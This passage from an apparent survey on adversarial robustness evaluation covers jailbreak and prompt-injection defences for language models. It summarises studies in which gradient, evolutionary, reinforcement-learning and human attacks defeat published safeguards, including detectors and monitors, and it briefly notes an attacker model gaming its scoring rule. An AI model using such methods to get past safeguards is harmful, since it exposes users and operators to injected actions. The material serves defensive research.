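*Auto-ART* reserves exact verification for networks with fewer than a million parameters, but randomised smoothing works at any size. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common label and derives a certified ℓ2 distance from how often the copies agree. The certificate is statistical and depends on the number of copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 93% of all possible noisy copies would get it too. If 1,000 copies all agree, that lower bound rises to 99.3%, which supports a larger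 certified distance.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks alone where proofs are possible, but they stress that a certificate covers only one image, one kind of distance and one budget. It doesn't cover the next image the system will receive, or a rotation or a sticker. In 2019, the best uncertified defences also seemed far more robust than anything researchers could certify, so a low certified figure may reflect the proof method more than the model.

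### What a paper must report

Carlini and colleagues would rather see a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks than a long one of similar attacks at default settings. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the following:

- The threat model, including the distance, the budget and anything the attacker is assumed not to know.
- Clean accuracy and the per-example worst case over all attacks, with the number of images and the margin of error.
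- The result of each attack run on every image, and how many images only a weaker attack broke.
- The loss, steps, step size, restarts, query limit and software for each attack, and how the evaluator chose them.
- At least one adaptive attack, with an explanation of what the designers thought most likely to defeat the defence.
- Accuracy at a range of budgets, up to one where the attacks always succeed. For a detector, the ROC curve as well.
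- The same attacks on the model without the defence, which should succeed.
- Up-to-date figures for earlier defences. If a defence claimed 99% and a later attack left 80%, the comparison should use 80%.
- The code, the trained model that produced the results, the saved adversarial images and a one-line command that classifies an image with the full defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as they did evaluating them.

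## Applying the same set to language models

Defences for language models mostly try to stop one of two attacks. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get content that the model should refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or an email. Injections matter most for agents, models that can act through tools, such as by sending messages or deleting files.

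Evaluations of these defences usually report the attack success rate, which is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. A low rate can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The main difficulty for an attacker is that tokens can't be changed slightly. An attacker can move a pixel value a little in the direction of the gradient, but every change to text replaces a whole token, and the gradient at the old token may be a poor guide to the effect of the new one. The number of possible inputs matters less, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token passages, far fewer than the candidates for a single CIFAR-10 image.

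Language models also have no agreed perturbation budget. For an image, the budget keeps the true label the same. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, however the user phrases the request, so limiting the distance from an original prompt would serve no clear purpose. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* and add that without a limit, it is hard to say what counts as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

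Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a limit on how unusual the text may be. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of existing text and used the counts to estimate how likely each token is to follow another. For a window of eight tokens, $w_1$ to $w_8$, the perplexity is

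$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The attacker must keep a window's perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. If four of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a million and the other three each have a probability of one in 100, the perplexity is about 19,000 and the window passes. Replacing one of the one-in-100 pairs with a fifth one-in-a-million pair raises the perplexity to about 72,000, and the window fails.

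This limit makes attacks easier to compare, but it does little to stop them. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the strongest attack to stay within the limit, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 89% to 82%. They chose not to measure perplexity with the defended model, partly because each attempt would then require much more computation from the attacker. Attacks might fail for that reason alone, making the model look more robust than it was.

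### The counterpart of each attack

| Attack on an image classifier | Counterpart for a language model | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gradient search over tokens, such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) | The model's parameters and gradients |
| Transfer | Prompts or web pages optimised against another model and reused unchanged | No earlier access to the target |
| Score-based | Random search guided by the probabilities of possible next tokens | Those probabilities |
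| Hard-label | Search guided by the replies alone, often with a second language model rewriting the prompt | The model's replies |
| General-purpose | A fixed public set of prompts | The model's replies |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access, which correspond to the white-box, score-based and hard-label rows. Knowledge of the defence is separate from access. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients. An evaluation should state both what the attacker can access and what they know.

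Prompts written for one model often fail on another. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) took attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen model and replayed them against a Llama model with the same defence. Only 7% worked on the first try. A failed transfer attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image classifiers.

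### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They used four families of attack and chose for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

- **Gradient search.** They used GCG, and only against one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes attacks, sees the replies and a score, and updates its own weights to score higher.
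- **Evolutionary search.** A language model revises the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model scores the results. Each run could make up to 800 queries.
- **Human testers.** More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
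| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
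| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's, and it is about the same as an undefended model's. The search against MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and 76% of the time without that knowledge.

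Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's own test procedure, so these figures aren't a ranking. The results also depend on the underlying model. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the evolutionary search for some of these defences on two models.

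| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. An evaluator who used it to test a new defence on that model would have measured a 0% attack success rate whether or not the defence worked.

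Some of the broken defences still reduced the search's success rate. PIGuard lowered it from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore don't apply to that kind of design.

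### Human testers and automated search

The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the human testers in 100%, counting a scenario as a success if at least one person succeeded.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario independently while the search ran only once, without restarts. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. Still, the search missed attacks that people found, so an evaluator can't rely on it alone.

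The share of human submissions that succeeded is a much worse measure. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% with it, but the detector probably did not make the model easier to attack. Participants differed greatly in skill, and the prizes rewarded shorter prompts, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for outsiders to try. They also want human testers to know the details of the defence, which the competition's participants did not know.

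### Why the white-box rule loses its force

A score-based attack that beats the gradient attack is a warning sign of masked gradients in an image evaluation, but it may be normal in a language-model evaluation. Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks on ten open models. A random search guided by token probabilities, designed by some of the researchers behind the Square Attack, succeeded 89% of the time on average. GCG, which uses gradients, averaged 28%, and PAIR, which uses only the models' replies, averaged 13%.

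Nobody had designed these models to mask gradients. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model to see which works best, so an unreliable gradient produces a poor shortlist. Its objective is also only a proxy for the attacker's aim. It raises the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, but such a reply can still be harmless. Rando and colleagues consider such gradient-guided searches roughly as efficient as random search.

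The two attacks in this comparison differ in their prompts as well as in their use of gradients. The random search placed each request inside a fixed template, while GCG only added tokens after the request. The template may account for much of the gap.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with two text-only attacks, PAIR and TAP, on six models and found no consistent order of strength. GCG was the strongest on three models and TAP on the other three. Against a Qwen model trained with an earlier defence, GCG succeeded 23.4% of the time and TAP 40.3%. Against a Qwen model trained with the paper's own method, GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time and TAP 10.0%. That method trains the model to resist readable prompts, and GCG produces unreadable ones, so the order probably reflects the training more than the quality of the gradients.

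Better algorithms may restore some of the advantage of gradient-based attacks. The AI-designed attacks in *Claudini* succeeded 100% of the time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

An evaluator with full access should still run the black-box attacks and score each request by its worst result across all the attacks. But if a black-box attack does best, that alone is no longer a reason to suspect a problem with the gradients.

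### Attempts and computing budgets

A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

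Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a failure probability climbing towards certainty, which somewhat overstates the data. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed rate of 63% suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Even so, the one-attempt figure understates a persistent attacker's success by a factor of 13.

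Bayoumi and colleagues tested how much of this effect comes from learning from the replies and how much from trying again. On 100 harmful requests to an undefended Qwen model, a fixed set of prompts succeeded 33 times. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded 72 times when it could read the replies and 70 times when it couldn't, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra attempts.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence is not computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Boreiko and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations each attack uses, which makes attacks comparable across hardware.

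More computation on one attack doesn't replace a second kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a guard model, a separate model that checks prompts and replies. A genetic search succeeded against it only 3% of the time, while an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded 19% with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Graders that make mistakes

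A program can check whether an image classifier's label is wrong, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, which evaluators usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these graders count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless, and that attackers can also fool the grader. They add that a defence that filters replies with a model similar to the grader can score almost perfectly, because both models miss the same harmful replies.

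An automated attack may also learn to exploit its scoring rule. Nasr and colleagues saw this when their reinforcement-learning attacker scored highly against StruQ without achieving anything meaningful. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo uses program code to determine success, but its checks sometimes failed too, and human judges had to settle appeals during the competition.

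The choice of grader can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that strips instructions out of untrusted text before a model uses it. Searching the replies for the attacker's chosen words gave a defended rate of 25% without the system and 85% with it. A grader that checked whether the reply carried out the injected instruction gave 27% and 94%. A third method, which also took the system's separate monitor into account, gave 97.6% and 98%. The system therefore appeared to raise the defended rate by 60 points, 67 points or less than one point, depending on the method.

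Shkolnikov used the second method for the main result and, as should be routine, checked it against the judgments of a person who didn't know which replies came from the defended system. The kappa between the two was 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of grader errors on the measured success rate. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful. With one attempt per request, false successes add about 2 points to the success rate. With ten attempts, an attacker who never succeeds will appear to succeed on 18% of requests. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that grader error doesn't affect their comparisons because the same classifier scored everything. This argument holds for defences tested with the same number of attempts, but it is weaker for their comparison of one attempt with ten.

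### Defences made of several parts

Developers often combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards fail on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures, and each σ measures how much a safeguard's results vary from one input to the next. If each safeguard fails on 30% of attacks, 9% of attacks get past both when the failures are independent, and about 22% do when the correlation is 0.6.

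Attacking each safeguard separately doesn't reveal this correlation, because the attacker uses a different prompt each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three measurements, none of which can replace the others: whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard, whether the same prompts can, and how often an attacker defeats the complete system.

In a test of seven stacked safeguards, estimates from the separate safeguards understated how often attacks got past the full stack, wherever the data were precise enough to compare. The estimates also understated the share of harmless requests that the stack would refuse, which was predicted to be 60% and measured at 83%.

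One weak component can undermine a whole defence. In the first version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence, a classifier decided which prompts needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final version protects every request.

### Whether anyone can measure progress

Rando and colleagues conclude that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. They also point out that companies update closed models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

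Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that researchers may have moved from toy problems to real ones, since small pixel changes were only a stand-in for real threats. Another objection is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks, because "harmful" has no exact definition. It is weaker for prompt injection, as they partly acknowledge, because an evaluator can check, for example, whether an agent sent a forbidden email. They recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, well-defined problems. Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity limit is one attempt to define such a problem.

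### The case for fixed prompt sets

Fixed public prompt sets are the closest thing to a ready-made test for language models. They take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and every defence faces the same prompts. They also represent one real kind of attacker fairly well, someone who tries once and gives up. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of the adaptive attacker's first attempt was always within 7 percentage points of the fixed set's. Nasr and colleagues likewise think detectors that stronger attacks defeat are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

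The main argument against fixed sets is that designers can train defences on similar prompts, while a real attacker will write new ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero results on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Old sets also stop being informative. Bayoumi and colleagues set aside two well-known sets because even their undefended models resisted about 98% or more of the prompts.

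A fixed set can also rank defences wrongly. On a Llama model, Bayoumi and colleagues compared spotlighting with a self-reminder, a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. The fixed set succeeded 7.0% of the time against spotlighting and 8.0% against the self-reminder. With ten attempts, the rates were 31.3% and 16.3%, so a developer who chose spotlighting for its slightly better score on the fixed set would have picked the defence that failed about twice as often.

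A fixed set of prompts is therefore a sensible first test. If a defence fails it, the evaluator can stop there. A pass is informative only if the same prompts often succeed against the undefended model, and even then the result applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

### How evaluation changed in 2026

Many defence papers from 2026 report both a fixed test and an adaptive one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares seven existing defences under the strongest attack of each kind. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model.

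The adaptive tests vary in quality. Paulus and colleagues ran all three of their standard attacks at default settings, so their results may understate what a tuned attack could do. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attacks, so it was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they used one hand-written template on a small model and that a stronger white-box test remains to be done.

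Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have done best so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check replies before the user saw them, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. All of those attacks came from the same automated attacker, though, so they are weaker evidence than 15,000 attacks from a variety of attackers would be.

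Shkolnikov's system had a defended rate of 94% on the fixed test and 87% against attackers who adapted to it. With only 30 scenarios per attack, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 70% to 95%, so the difference could be chance. The system also comes with a proof that untrusted text can never authorise an action, provided the code that labels each input and enforces the rules is secure. The proof combines a check of 8,729 input configurations with a mathematical argument that extends the result to inputs of any depth. Like a certificate for an image, the proof has a limited scope. It covers the system's actions, but an attacker may still be able to change what the model writes.
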